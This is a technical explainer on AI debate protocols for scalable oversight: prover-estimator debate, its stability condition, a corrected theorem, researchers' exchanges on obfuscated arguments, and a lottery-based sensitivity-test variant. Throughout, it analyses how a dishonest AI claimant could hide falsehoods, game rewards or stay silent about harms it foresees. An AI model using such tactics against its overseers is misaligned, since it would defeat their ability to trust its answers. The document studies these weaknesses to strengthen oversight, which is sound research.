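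The exponential term forces *q* to be a small constant. 2<sup>3*q*</sup> is 4,096 with four subclaims per step, about a billion with ten, and about 10<sup>18</sup> with twenty. A claimant with a lot of evidence could present it in small groups over more levels, but the bound also rises steeply with depth.

It does so because of η. An honest claimant earns only 1/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup>, so η has to be a small fraction of that, or the tolerance would cover the difference between honesty and lying. If the fraction is 5%, η in the one-level example is 0.05/16, or about 0.003, and the bound, leaving out constants, is 1.7 billion times *n*. For ρ = 4, each further level makes η four times smaller and so multiplies the bound by 16. The complete argument grows by a factor of *q* per level, so in a deep debate the bound improves on working through the complete argument only if *q* is larger than ρ<sup>2</sup>.

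An argument with four subclaims that must all be true falls well short of this, since *q* and ρ are both 4. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a saving over doubly-efficient debate for arguments much wider than ρ, where no small group of subclaims decides the outcome. Their figure is an upper limit on the objector's size, and they leave open how large it has to be. A much smaller trained model might do as well.

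A more basic limitation is that nobody can carry out the construction. Each correction compares the objector's ratings with the true answers to the subclaims, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues note are available only with exponential computation. Anyone who had those answers would not need the debate. The proof shows that a good objector of limited size exists, but not how to find one.

Training would have to find a small enough objector from the rewards alone. The rewards carry some of the same information, because an objector loses points when the claimant can beat its ratings, but no theorem guarantees that this works. In a reply to Barnes, the researcher Jacob Pfau wondered whether this was her real objection, and whether proving only that such an objector exists was too weak a result to matter in practice.

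### Why the claimant has to commit first

The construction begins with a fixed claimant, so the objector needs a new list of corrections if the claimant changes its strategy. The result is therefore a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the claimant commits to a strategy first and the objector plays its best response.

Going first does not hurt an honest claimant. If the subclaims are solvable and the arguments are stable, the claimant is guaranteed a minimum reward against any objector, even one with unlimited computing power. A dishonest claimant that goes first gives the objector a chance to learn how it tends to argue.

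Brown-Cohen and colleagues derive from this how often the claimant will be right. It is easiest to follow if one measures rewards in units of 1/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup>, the profit from an honest debate. Suppose the claimant can solve the subclaims on all but a fraction ε of questions, and has stable arguments on all but another ε. By being honest, it can earn at least 1 − 2ε. Now suppose it adopts a strategy that gives wrong answers to a fraction γ of questions. The objector can hold it to 1 − γ, plus ε for the tolerance η and up to another ε because the objector's own play may be slightly below its best. The claimant may also be slightly below its best, by up to ε. If the two strategies are in equilibrium, switching to honesty cannot gain it more than that last ε:

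(1 − 2ε) − (1 − γ + 2ε) < ε, and so γ < 5ε.

With ε at 1%, the claimant answers more than 95% of questions correctly.

Based on the theorem, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the objector several times for every update to the claimant, so that the claimant always trains against a near-best response. They add that the claimant's average reward shows whether training has succeeded, because it falls below a known threshold if training has failed. This test is reliable only if the objector is near its best. The claimant that profited from an objector's blanket denials earned 3/4 with a false answer, far above the 1/16 for honest play.

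Training may not reliably reach such an equilibrium. Li and colleagues regard the guarantee as much weaker than the one in earlier protocols, where honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does. They consider the earlier kind of equilibrium far more stable to train for. In experiments with prover-estimator games, *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) found that the incentives at equilibrium did not reliably carry over to models trained by gradient descent.

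### An average over many questions

The guarantee also holds only on average, so single debates can be misleading. A claimant that always says "too low" and has one unknown false subclaim scores 1/4 in three debates out of four, which is four times the honest claimant's 1/16. All its losses fall in the remaining quarter. Even after 130 debates, its average still has about a one-in-twenty chance of being above 1/16, so training has to average over enough debates for the difference to show.

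Repeating the debate on a single question would not necessarily help. Suppose the objector gives the third of four subclaims a 3/4 probability of being true, which is reasonable given what it knows, and the claimant always picks that subclaim and calls the rating too high. Over many questions, the third subclaim is false a quarter of the time, so the claimant earns nothing on average. But on a question where the third subclaim is false, the claimant earns 3/4 in every repetition, and the objector loses despite its reasonable rating.

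This may be enough for training, which rewards whatever does best on average, but it gives less assurance to a user with one question. Under the theorem, the trained claimant is right about nearly all questions drawn from the same distribution as the training questions. The theorem does not identify which ones, and it does not cover questions of a different kind. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote that they believed an average-case analysis was necessary, though they had no proof. Li and colleagues have since obtained a guarantee for each individual question by changing the rules so that the objector again chooses the subclaim, this time at random with carefully computed odds.

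## The stability requirement: which honest arguments are rejected

An honest claimant in prover-estimator debate can count on its reward only if its argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims have only a limited effect on the verdict. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with the number ρ. Suppose the subclaims have correct answers *z*\*, which the aggregator *M* turns into the correct verdict. Now draw a set of answers *z* at random, in any way that leaves each single answer wrong with probability at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every such way of drawing them,

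Pr[*M*(*z*) ≠ *M*(*z*\*)] ≤ ρε.

The errors may be independent or may all occur at once. The definition has to hold in the worst case, so the relevant measure is the damage errors can do when they cluster.

### Three aggregators compared

Li and colleagues give the example of an AI system that has done social science research and must defend a statistical assumption. It argues that most published papers on the subject are sound and support the assumption. Each paper is a subclaim, and the aggregator is a majority vote.

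Suppose there are 99 papers and 66 support the assumption. The verdict changes only if at least 17 of the 66 are wrong, which would leave 49, fewer than half. If each is wrong with probability at most ε, the average number of wrong papers among the 66 is at most 66ε. Because a change requires at least 17 errors, its probability is at most 66ε/17, or about 3.9ε. For a large number of papers with two thirds in favour, the bound is about 4ε.

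If only 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, a single error among them is enough to flip the verdict. An adversary can pick one of the 50 at random and make it wrong. Each of the 50 is then wrong only 2% of the time, but the verdict is wrong every time, so ρ = 50. When all *q* subclaims must be true, the same strategy makes each subclaim wrong with probability 1/*q*, and ρ = *q*.

| Aggregator | Errors needed to change the verdict | ρ | Highest chance of a changed verdict if each subclaim is wrong 1% of the time |
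|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, 66 of 99 in favour | 17 | 3.9 | 3.9% |
| Majority, 50 of 99 in favour | 1 | 50 | 50% |
| All 99 must be true | 1 | 99 | 99% |

The last aggregator is fragile only when the claimant answers that all 99 subclaims are true. If the claimant answers that they are not all true, and knows a false one, the verdict can change only if the answer to that subclaim changes, so ρ = 1. A counterexample is therefore a very stable argument, but a proof that none exists may be very fragile.

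### How an objector exploits a fragile argument

The stakes are the same as in the earlier example, with ρ = 4 and one level of decomposition. The claimant now defends a true claim with 100 subclaims, all of which are true and needed.

An objector that admits the claim is true loses 1/16, or 0.0625. It can instead rate the claim 0 and each subclaim 99%, as if one unknown subclaim were false. The claimant can again pick any subclaim and call its rating too low, but it earns only 0.01, because the rating was off by only that much. The objector loses less than a sixth of what it would have lost by being honest, so training would teach it to deny a claim that it has correctly judged to be true. With these stakes, the objector loses less by denying the claim in any argument of this kind with more than 16 subclaims.

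The trick fails against the majority of 66 papers. To justify a rating of 0, the objector must say that at least 17 of the 66 are always wrong together, and so must assign at least one paper a doubt of 17/66, or about 26%. The claimant picks that paper and earns 0.26, four times what the objector would have lost by telling the truth.

A designer could accommodate the argument with 100 subclaims by setting ρ to 100. But an honest claimant would then be guaranteed a reward of only 1/100<sup>2</sup>, or 0.0001, and training would have to distinguish this from the zero that a liar earns on average. With ρ = 4, a claimant with one unknown false subclaim still had a one-in-twenty chance of beating the honest reward after 130 debates. With ρ = 100, it takes about 2.7 million debates to reduce that chance to one in twenty, whereas a judge could read all the subclaims directly by reading 100 statements.

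### The completeness proof

For stable arguments, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that no objector can push an honest claimant's average reward below 1/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup>. The claimant's strategy is to answer truthfully, say correctly whether each rating is too low or too high, and always pick the subclaim whose rating is furthest from the truth.

Let *e*<sub>*d*</sub> be the distance between the objector's rating of the main claim and the correct answer, which is 1 or 0. Let *e*<sub>*d*−1</sub> be the same distance for the subclaim the claimant picks in the first round, and so on down to *e*<sub>0</sub> for the subclaim a human judges.

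Consider the round that starts from a claim with error *e*<sub>*k*</sub>. The claimant picks the worst-rated subclaim, so no subclaim's rating is off by more than *e*<sub>*k*−1</sub>. By stability, the aggregator then returns the wrong answer with probability at most ρ*e*<sub>*k*−1</sub>. The objector had earlier been wrong by *e*<sub>*k*</sub>, so its new ratings put the claim closer to the truth by at least *e*<sub>*k*</sub> − ρ*e*<sub>*k*−1</sub>. The stake is 1/ρ<sup>*k*</sup>, and the claimant's average reward for the round is at least

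(*e*<sub>*k*</sub> − ρ*e*<sub>*k*−1</sub>)/ρ<sup>*k*</sup> = *e*<sub>*k*</sub>/ρ<sup>*k*</sup> − *e*<sub>*k*−1</sub>/ρ<sup>*k*−1</sup>.

This bound may be negative in some rounds, but each round subtracts exactly what the next one adds. With the human judgment, which is worth *e*<sub>0</sub>, the total is

(*e*<sub>*d*</sub>/ρ<sup>*d*</sup> − *e*<sub>*d*−1</sub>/ρ<sup>*d*−1</sup>) + … + (*e*<sub>1</sub>/ρ − *e*<sub>0</sub>) + *e*<sub>0</sub> = *e*<sub>*d*</sub>/ρ<sup>*d*</sup>.

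The sum telescopes, leaving only the objector's error about the main claim, so nothing the objector does later can reduce its total penalty. The stake grows by a factor of exactly ρ per round so that the other terms cancel.

The first draw adds (1 − *e*<sub>*d*</sub>)/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup>, since it matches the claimant's answer with probability 1 − *e*<sub>*d*</sub>. Because ρ is at least 1, the objector does best to set *e*<sub>*d*</sub> = 0, which leaves the claimant with 1/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup>.

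The table shows a true claim broken down over two levels, with four subclaims at each step, all true and all needed. The stakes for ρ = 4 are 1/64, 1/16, 1/4 and 1.

| The objector's play | First draw | First check | Second check | Human judgment | Claimant's average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admits the main claim | 1/64 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **1/64** |
| Denies it, then admits all four subclaims | 0 | 1/16 | 0 | 0 | **1/16** |
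| Denies it, rates the subclaims 3/4, then admits everything below them | 0 | 0 | 1/16 | 0 | **1/16** |
| Denies it, rates the subclaims 3/4 and the endpoints 15/16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/16 | **1/16** |

The objector can postpone the loss by spreading its doubt more thinly, but the stakes rise as fast as the doubt shrinks.

### Fragile truths and false claims

The proof that false claims lose requires only an objector whose ratings the claimant cannot beat, and such an objector exists whether or not the argument is stable. Brown-Cohen and Irving therefore describe stability as necessary for usefulness but not for safety. If every argument the claimant can find for a true answer is fragile, the protocol rejects the answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this unavoidable because the protocol cannot tell true fragile arguments from false ones.

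"Safety" here means only that the claimant earns roughly nothing for a false answer. It may also earn roughly nothing for a true one, and on such questions the reward gives it little incentive to answer truthfully. Barnes and Christiano wanted debate to make a model reveal what it knows, especially the consequences it expects from a plan it recommends. But if a model knows that a plan will do harm and can show this only by a long chain of steps, debate gives it little reason to say so, and a user would be wrong to take its silence as reassurance.

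### The error in the 2025 preprint

The definition of stability above is a corrected version, which limits the errors in each subclaim's *marginal* probability, its overall chance of being true. The June 2025 preprint, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras, limited the errors in each subclaim's *conditional* probability, its probability given the outcomes of earlier subclaims, and its main theorem was wrong as a result. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and became coauthors on the July 2026 version.

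The earlier obfuscated argument, with one unknown false subclaim out of four, shows the difference. If the system draws "true" for the first three subclaims, the objector rates the fourth 0. Under the earlier rules, the debate continued with this conditional rating. But the draws are random and don't reveal which subclaim is false, so the fourth is still true with probability 3/4. A claimant that picked it and said "too low" would therefore earn 3/4 on average for a false answer. Under the corrected rules, the claimant cannot do this because it has to beat the overall rating of 3/4.

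The correction makes stability much harder to satisfy. If each of the 66 supporting papers has a 10% chance of being wrong regardless of which others are wrong, as in the old definition, 17 or more will be wrong about once in 5,000 cases. If the 10% limit applies only to each paper's overall probability, 17 of them can be wrong together in 39% of cases.

Under the old definition, a verdict could therefore be far more reliable than the evidence behind it, and the 2025 theorem assumed a ρ of 1/2. Under the new definition, ρ is at least 1 for any argument that errors can overturn, because the worst case is chosen from a set that always includes the case where all the errors coincide.

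### Arguments in which every step matters

A mathematical proof usually depends on every step, so one false lemma invalidates it. Much careful reasoning outside mathematics has the same structure, including the honest arguments about physics that Barnes and Christiano wrote out. In the comments under Brown-Cohen and Irving's announcement, Thomas Kwa asked for an example of a claim that might have no stable argument. Barnes answered that any argument in which errors can accumulate is "out", and gave conjunctive arguments and proofs that need every step as examples.

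She was describing the 2025 definition. The corrected one admits chains in principle, but the honest reward becomes tiny. A proof of 1,024 steps, split four ways five times, has ρ = 4 and guarantees its claimant 1/4<sup>6</sup>, or 1/4,096, which is less than the 1/1,024 chance of finding a single faulty step by checking one at random. In the RSA-2048 example, the primality test takes roughly a billion elementary operations, which is thirty rounds of halving, so the honest claimant's guaranteed reward is only about one part in two billion.

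Brown-Cohen and colleagues have three answers to this objection.

Fragile arguments deserve suspicion when they rest on fuzzy judgments. Li and colleagues say the same, and Chen and colleagues reached a similar view from their work on proofs without an objector. If people judge each of the 99 papers correctly 98% of the time, with independent mistakes, they will get a true majority of 50 to 49 wrong in about 35% of cases, but almost never one of 66 to 33. Researchers who pool medical or scientific studies already test for this fragility by dropping one study at a time and checking whether the conclusion still holds. The protocol's own history is another example. An outside group found the error in its main theorem, and the correction appeared thirteen months after the preprint.

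But ρ depends only on how the subclaims combine, not on how certain they are. Suppose an argument has 1,000 necessary steps, each so simple that a judge would get it wrong once in a million times. The whole argument then has a 99.9% chance of passing a full check. An objector can still rate every step 99.9% and the conclusion 0. The judge will side with the claimant on whichever step is picked, and the claimant will earn a thousandth of a point. A parliamentary vote of 50 to 49 is equally fragile, but people trust the result if the clerks recorded every vote. The answer therefore works for fuzzy evidence but gives no reason to distrust long chains of exact steps.

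**The claimant needs only one stable argument.** It may have many fragile arguments for the same conclusion, but those will lose on average, so it will learn to use the stable one. For example, a programmer can offer 100 varied tests and propose that the program works if at least 90 succeed, rather than defend 10,000 lines of code that must all be right. If all 100 tests succeed, it would take 11 errors to change the verdict, and ρ is about 9. This argument is more stable, but it offers a weaker kind of support, because a program can pass 100 tests and still fail on an input that nobody tried.

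Making an existing chain stable by adding evidence is harder. In 2025, Brown-Cohen and Irving proposed collecting several independent pieces of evidence for every human judgment and taking a majority vote, following John von Neumann's method for building reliable machines from unreliable parts. They proved that enough independent evidence would give stability under the old definition, but under the corrected one, voting on each link makes the chain less stable. Suppose each link in a 100-link chain has three confirmations, and two are enough to establish it. An objector can say that one unknown link is false because two of its confirmations are wrong. Under that objection, any given confirmation is wrong with probability 1/100 × 2/3, or 1/150, so ρ rises from 100 to 150.

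The stricter definition does at least account for shared errors. The forum note *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction* calculates how such errors would have affected the 2025 method. If eleven independent sources are each wrong 5% of the time, the majority is wrong about six times in a million. If all eleven rely on the same flawed assumption, each can still be wrong 5% of the time, but the majority is then wrong 5% of the time too, and adding more sources of the same kind does not help. With a correlation of just 1% between errors, any number of sources is worth at most about 100 independent ones. Checking the sources one at a time does not reveal that their errors are correlated.

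Under the corrected rules, shared errors can still make the aggregator itself wrong. "Most sound papers support it, so it is true" is a stable argument, but it leads to a false conclusion if the whole field has made the same mistake. Brown-Cohen and Irving list as an open question whether a judge who sees three pieces of evidence can tell if they are independent. A claimant that replaces a valid chain with a majority of evidence gains stability, but everyone then has to trust that the majority is reliable.

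Re-encoding a problem mathematically can also create stability, by spreading a single error in the original over a large share of the new subclaims, which makes it easy to catch. Irving pointed out in the comments that this would make the stability requirement trivial if it were the only requirement. The theorem avoids this by also requiring that the claimant can answer every subclaim correctly, and a claimant that understands the original problem may not know how to answer the re-encoded questions. So the claimant needs a stable argument made of subclaims it can answer and ending in questions that people can judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that some problems will have no such argument.

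The claimant can prove a mathematical subclaim in a proof checker such as Lean, where a computer checks every step. The lemma then enters the debate as one subclaim, however long its proof, and an objector that assigns it a probability below 1 gains nothing by spreading its doubt over the proof's steps. This largely answers the objection for pure mathematics. Computer checking also resolves the RSA-2048 example, because a judge with a computer can run the primality test.

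It does so by removing the chain from the debate. The claimant must write out the formal proof in full, as in doubly-efficient debate, so recursion saves the claimant no work. Someone must also confirm that the formal statement has the same meaning as the original question. That adds one link, which has little effect because two subclaims that must both be true have a ρ of only 2.

Lean helps less with chains of facts about the world. An investigator may conclude that a machine failed because a seal cracked, that the seal cracked because it was cold, and that it was cold because somebody had switched off a heater. Lean can confirm that the conclusion follows from these claims, but people still have to judge whether each claim is true. A chain of three or four such links does little harm, but an honest argument with a hundred of them remains unprotected.

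### Barnes, Irving and Pfau on what the result changes

Barnes admired the technical work but wrote under the 2025 announcement that it should not substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She found the title, which includes the phrase "avoiding obfuscation", "a bit misleading" and believed it would change in the next version. The July 2026 version has the same title, but in its abstract Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that they mitigate the problem.

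Pfau asked her why, and argued that even if she had always seen obfuscation as a problem of completeness, the result should be news to most other people who worry about it. Her original report aimed to distinguish certain honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and a protocol that rejects both kinds doesn't do that, so by that standard her verdict is fair. But Pfau has a point too, because removing a liar's incentive to obfuscate, even in theory, changes what training would reward.

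Barnes saw two grounds for hope: obfuscation may be rare in practice, and debaters may usually have a short, stable argument for what they know. On the first, she thought it plausible that her recipe for obfuscating arbitrary claims would fail, given fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is structured. On the second, she thought counterexamples were easy to find but might be uncommon. She cited Christiano's example of unsupervised translation, where a model learns to translate without ever seeing a text alongside its translation. She also allowed that the honest debaters in her experiments may have used the wrong tactics, and could have built more stable arguments from independent lines of evidence.

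Her other hope was for a protocol that recognizes when the debaters could find a flaw if there were one. In a proof about primality, their mathematical concepts let them see quickly whether a proposed lemma is correct. They have no comparable concepts for finding a factor. A protocol that could detect this difference could accept long, fragile arguments of the first kind and reject those of the second. Prover-estimator debate accepts or rejects arguments based on how their subclaims combine, so it doesn't make this distinction.

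Irving agreed with her comment. He said that the UK AISI team hoped to see more experiments with human participants, and to build datasets that test for obfuscated arguments. In his view, most experiments since the original report had been too weak to detect the problem, so their failure to find it is weak evidence that the problem is absent.

Barnes wanted future experiments to test whether well-informed, trained judges who engage deeply with each debate reach the right answer with very high reliability. The common alternative is to look for a statistically significant improvement over some baseline. That requires many debates, so each has to be cheap and shallow, which leaves little room for an obfuscated argument. Irving said he had recently made the same point about high standards to Pfau.

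Pfau proposed a dataset for measuring how often stable arguments exist. Each question is whether a certain textbook uses theorem *Y* to prove theorem *X*. The debaters can see the textbook's proof, but the judge cannot. A dishonest debater can present a different valid proof, so the honest one has to argue from what makes a proof natural or clear, which is close to the judgment a researcher uses to decide what to try next. Pfau wrote that it was unclear what independent evidence would look like in such cases.

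## Debate with a sensitivity test: the objector may reject fragile arguments

In prover-estimator debate, a claimant with a fragile argument can play every round correctly and still earn almost nothing. Li and colleagues, three of whom had corrected that protocol's theory, made the stability requirement part of the rules of a new protocol. The objector tests each argument for fragility before the debate goes deeper, and a claimant whose argument fails the test loses immediately. If the argument passes, the objector picks a subclaim by lottery. It doesn't have to know which subclaim is false or even estimate the probability that a given subclaim is false.

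The debaters and the judge agree in advance on an aggregator, a number of levels *d* and a limit ρ. A debate then goes as follows:

1. The claimant answers the main question yes or no.
2. The claimant splits the claim into *q* subclaims and answers each of them. If the aggregator does not turn these answers into the claimant's earlier answer, the claimant loses.
3. The objector calculates how sensitive the verdict is to errors in these answers. If the result is above ρ, the claimant loses.
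4. Otherwise the objector draws one subclaim at random, with odds taken from the same calculation. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for that subclaim.
5. After *d* levels, a person answers the last subclaim. The claimant wins if its own answer matches and loses if it doesn't.

In the earlier example of 66 supporting papers out of 99, at least 17 of the 66 must be bad if the claim is false. An objector who picks one of the 66 at random, without reading any, therefore has at least a 26% chance of picking a bad one. If the majority were only 50 to 49, the objector would win by pointing out how fragile the argument is.

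### Measuring fragility

A smaller argument shows how the calculation works. The claimant says that a drug lowers blood pressure and offers four subclaims. One is that the trial assigned patients to the drug at random, and the other three are that the first, second and third clinics each found an improvement. For the main claim to hold under the agreed aggregator, the randomization must be sound and at least two of the three clinics must have found an improvement. The claimant says that all four subclaims are true.

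The verdict changes if the randomization subclaim is false, or if any two of the clinic subclaims are. A set of answers is a *sensitive block* if reversing all of them together changes the verdict. The term comes from query complexity, the study of how many queries an algorithm must make.

To find the fractional block sensitivity, one gives every sensitive block *B* a weight *w*<sub>*B*</sub> of zero or more. For each subclaim, the weights of the blocks that contain it may add up to at most 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the largest possible total:

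max Σ<sub>*B*</sub> *w*<sub>*B*</sub>, where Σ<sub>*B* containing *i*</sub> *w*<sub>*B*</sub> ≤ 1 for every subclaim *i*.

In the drug example, the randomization block can have a weight of 1. Each pair of clinics can have a weight of 1/2, because every clinic belongs to two pairs. The total is 2.5.

This is a linear program, and like all linear programs it has a dual. The dual puts weights *t*<sub>*i*</sub> on the subclaims. The weights inside every sensitive block must add up to at least 1, and the aim is to make the total as small as possible:

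min Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *t*<sub>*i*</sub>, where *t*<sub>*i*</sub> ≥ 0 and Σ<sub>*i* in *B*</sub> *t*<sub>*i*</sub> ≥ 1 for every sensitive block *B*.

A weight of 1 on the randomization and 1/2 on each clinic is enough, and the total is again 2.5. The two programs always have the same optimum, by the duality theorem of linear programming.

Dividing the dual weights by their sum, 2.5, gives the lottery odds: 40% for the randomization subclaim and 20% for each clinic subclaim. The objector therefore has a 40% chance of finding a false subclaim if either the randomization subclaim or two clinic subclaims are false. If all four subclaims had equal odds, a liar could put the falsehood in the randomization subclaim and escape 75% of the time.

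The dual guarantees only a fair chance of finding an error. *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes the stricter version, which is to find the smallest set of subclaims that includes at least one from every sensitive block. Anyone who verified the whole set would be certain of the verdict. For the drug, the set consists of the randomization and any two clinics.

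Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that fractional block sensitivity equals the stability number ρ. If we multiply the block weights by a small error rate, we can read them as probabilities. At an error rate of 1%, the randomization is wrong 1% of the time and each pair of clinics is wrong together 0.5% of the time. Every subclaim is then wrong 1% of the time, and the verdict is wrong 2.5% of the time, the highest rate that such errors can cause.

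Uneven odds help most when one subclaim matters far more than the others. Suppose a claim holds only if one premise is true and a majority of 999 papers support the claim, and the claimant says that 666 do. The premise alone can overturn the verdict, so it gets a weight of 1, while the papers get a total weight of about 4. The objector picks the premise one time in five, so nine draws have an 87% chance of including it. Spot checks with even odds would have to cover about 870 of the 1,000 subclaims to do as well. The single-claimant proofs that Chen and colleagues designed rely on even spot checks, so they work only if no single answer can affect the verdict much.

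The test uses only the aggregator and the claimant's stated answers, so checking the result requires no knowledge of drugs or papers. An objector who says an argument is too fragile can list sensitive blocks with weights that total more than ρ, and a computer can confirm that they obey the limits, so a false accusation of fragility fails.

The calculation can be large, since the dual has a condition for every sensitive block. With 66 of 99 papers in favour, there are about 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> ways to choose 17 of them. The 66 papers are interchangeable, so the answer is a weight of 1/17 on each. An irregular aggregator with 99 inputs might be impractical to test. Li and colleagues assume that the parties agree on a simple aggregator.

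### Why the lottery finds errors

Suppose the claimant's answer to the current claim is wrong, and let *B* be the set of subclaims it has answered wrongly. The objector doesn't know which subclaims are in *B*.

Correct answers to all the subclaims would produce the correct verdict, whereas the claimant's answers produce the wrong one. So *B* has at least one member, and reversing the answers in *B* would change the verdict. That makes *B* a sensitive block, and its dual weights add up to at least 1. All the weights together add up to at most ρ, because otherwise the claimant would already have lost. The probability that the objector draws a subclaim from *B* is therefore

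Σ<sub>*i* in *B*</sub> *t*<sub>*i*</sub> / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *t*<sub>*j*</sub> ≥ 1/ρ.

If the objector draws a subclaim with a false answer, the claimant must defend that answer, and the same reasoning applies to the next split. Seeing the drawn subclaim before writing the next split doesn't help the claimant, because the bound holds for any split that passes the test. After *d* rounds, the probability that the debate has reached a false answer to a question a person can judge is at least 1/ρ<sup>*d*</sup>.

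An honest claimant has answered everything correctly, so it wins whichever subclaims the objector picks. An objector that knows where the error is can therefore go straight to it instead of choosing subclaims at random, without putting honest claimants at risk.

### The cost of a reliable answer

With 99 subclaims per split and five levels, the full argument has 99<sup>5</sup>, or about 9.5 billion, final questions. If ρ = 4, a single debate exposes a false answer with probability at least 1/4<sup>5</sup>, or 1/1,024, so about 4,700 independent debates are enough to expose it with 99% probability.

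An objector who has to guess has the same odds against this argument as against one with 1,024 final steps in ordinary recursive debate, even though this argument is nine million times as large. If each final question takes a person five minutes, the 4,700 debates take about 390 hours of human time, while reading the full argument would take about 90,000 years.

Doubly-efficient debate would need only one human judgment for this argument, but as Li and colleagues point out, the debaters would have to work through the whole tree. Writing out the tree's final steps at 1,000 per second would take 110 days. In the 4,700 debates, the claimant writes at most 2.3 million subclaims, which would take at most 39 minutes at the same rate.

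These figures assume that nobody has to check the splits. For a split to be valid, correct answers to the subclaims must settle the claim, and Li and colleagues assume that people can verify this easily. If a person had to approve all five splits in every debate, the number of human judgments could rise to about 28,000.

Choosing the limit ρ means choosing how much checking to do. The table keeps five levels and 99 papers per split, decided by majority vote.

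| Limit ρ | Smallest majority that passes | Chance that one debate exposes a false answer | Debates for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98 of 99 | at least 1 in 32 | about 145 |
| 4 | 66 of 99 | at least 1 in 1,024 | about 4,700 |
| 10 | 55 of 99 | at least 1 in 100,000 | about 460,000 |
| 50 | 50 of 99 | at least 1 in 312 million | about 1.4 billion |

The cost also climbs steeply with depth. At ρ = 4, three levels take about 290 debates and ten levels take about 4.8 million.

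A single debate gives a weak training signal, because a liar at ρ = 4 can win 1,023 debates out of 1,024. A designer would have to run thousands of debates per question or average over many questions.

### Arguments that need every step

If all 99 subclaims must be true, ρ is 99 and the dual weights are all equal. The lottery then has even odds, so it is no better than guessing. With five levels, reaching 99% confidence would take about 44 billion debates, more than four times the number of final questions.

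Under a limit of 4, such an argument loses in the first round. A claimant can try to avoid this by splitting its claim into only four necessary parts at a time. After five levels, the argument has at most 1,024 final steps, and people could read them all with less than a quarter of the effort of 4,700 debates.

The dishonest claimant in the RSA-2048 example now loses. It has to divide about 2<sup>1024</sup> possible factors into ranges, and after five four-way splits each range still contains about 2<sup>1014</sup> numbers, too many for a person to judge whether any is a factor. But the honest claimant also loses, because it cannot fit a billion steps of a primality test into the 1,024 parts that five splits produce.

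### Guarantees compared with prover-estimator debate

Debate with a sensitivity test works for the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate, so the new rules don't admit any honest arguments that prover-estimator debate excludes. One small gain is that the record shows whether a claimant lost because its argument was fragile or because someone found a false step, so a user can treat a claim with a fragile argument as unproven instead of false.

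The guarantee against lies is much stronger because it holds for each question, not just on average across questions. The claimant doesn't choose the subclaim, and the objector makes a fresh draw each time, so repeating the debate on the same question makes the answer more reliable.

Li and colleagues also call honesty a dominant strategy for both players, because an honest claimant wins against every objector and the lottery's odds hold against every claimant. In prover-estimator debate, the Stackelberg equilibrium required an objector built for one particular claimant. Li and colleagues prove their result about the game but report no training experiment.

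Unlike in prover-estimator debate, the objector can also safely know less than the claimant, because the claimant cannot steer the draw away from the error, no matter what it knows.

Wide splits are also feasible. For 99 papers, the exponential factor in the size of the earlier proof's objector would be about 10<sup>89</sup>, while the lottery needs only a random number.

### Honest mistakes

The honest claimant is certain to win only if it answers every subclaim correctly and human judgment is always right. Small lapses matter a great deal in deep debates.

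With one level of papers, a judge can easily tolerate a few errors by counting losses. A liar loses at least 26% of its debates, while a claimant with a true answer that is wrong about one paper in a hundred loses about 1%. With five levels, a liar may lose only one debate in 1,024, and a claimant with a true main answer that gets 1% of the final questions wrong loses about ten times as often. Those errors could leave the argument's verdict unchanged, since it changes only if many answers are wrong, but a rule that counts any lost debate as proof of a false answer would still reject the claimant's true answer when it loses. To avoid this, the claimant's error rate on the final questions has to be well below 1/ρ<sup>*d*</sup>.

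Random errors by human judges are easier to deal with. If people wrongly reject 1% of correct final answers, an honest claimant loses about 47 of 4,700 debates. The judge can put each of those final questions to two more people and count the loss only if all three reject the answer. If their errors are independent, an honest claimant then wrongly loses on about one main question in 200. The extra judgments don't correct a misconception that all three people share.

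### A lottery needs no expert

The objector's work is now mechanical enough that the judge could do it with a computer, so a second AI system that argues honestly is no longer needed, at least for stable arguments. Cryptographers have been working towards the same goal, starting from proofs with a single claimant.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) combines spot checks with a method much like cross-examination. The claimant works through the whole argument and records its answers, but doesn't send them. The judge then restores the claimant to the point where it finished and asks for one of the answers, then restores it again and asks for another. Because the claimant never remembers the previous question, it can't adapt its answers. As in Chen and colleagues' method, the result must hold even if a small fraction of the answers are wrong, but here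 the judge needs no cryptography.

In a proof-of-concept test, Guan and colleagues replaced human judgment with a program that recognizes handwritten digits. The computations called this program between 256 and 67 million times, and the judge needed a median of about 76 calls to check a computation. The claimant still has to carry out the complete computation, which it doesn't have to do in the debate with a lottery. The method also fails if the claimant can keep notes somewhere that the judge doesn't reset.

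### Why about ρ<sup>*d*</sup> queries are necessary

Li and colleagues also prove that better rules could not reduce this drawback by much. They treat an honest objector and the judge as a single checker that sees the whole tree and may talk to the claimant without limit. But the checker can learn what people would say about a final question only by asking, and it may ask at most *m* times.

If every split in the tree has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ, then the sensitive blocks of final questions in the whole tree can have weights that total at least ρ<sup>*d*</sup>. If we pick one of these blocks at random, in proportion to its weight, any given question is in it with probability at most 1/ρ<sup>*d*</sup>. The checker's *m* queries therefore hit the chosen block at most *m*/ρ<sup>*d*</sup> times on average, so at least one block is hit no more often than that.

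If people's answers to the questions in this neglected block were all reversed, the correct answer to the main question would be reversed too. But unless the checker asks about the block, it sees the same debate and gives the same verdict. Its probability of accepting the claim therefore differs between the two situations by at most *m*/ρ<sup>*d*</sup>.

A checker that is right 99% of the time in both situations needs at least 0.98 × ρ<sup>*d*</sup> queries, or about 1,000 for ρ = 4 and five levels. The lottery needs 4,700, so no other protocol of this kind could reduce the number of queries by more than a factor of about five on such a tree.

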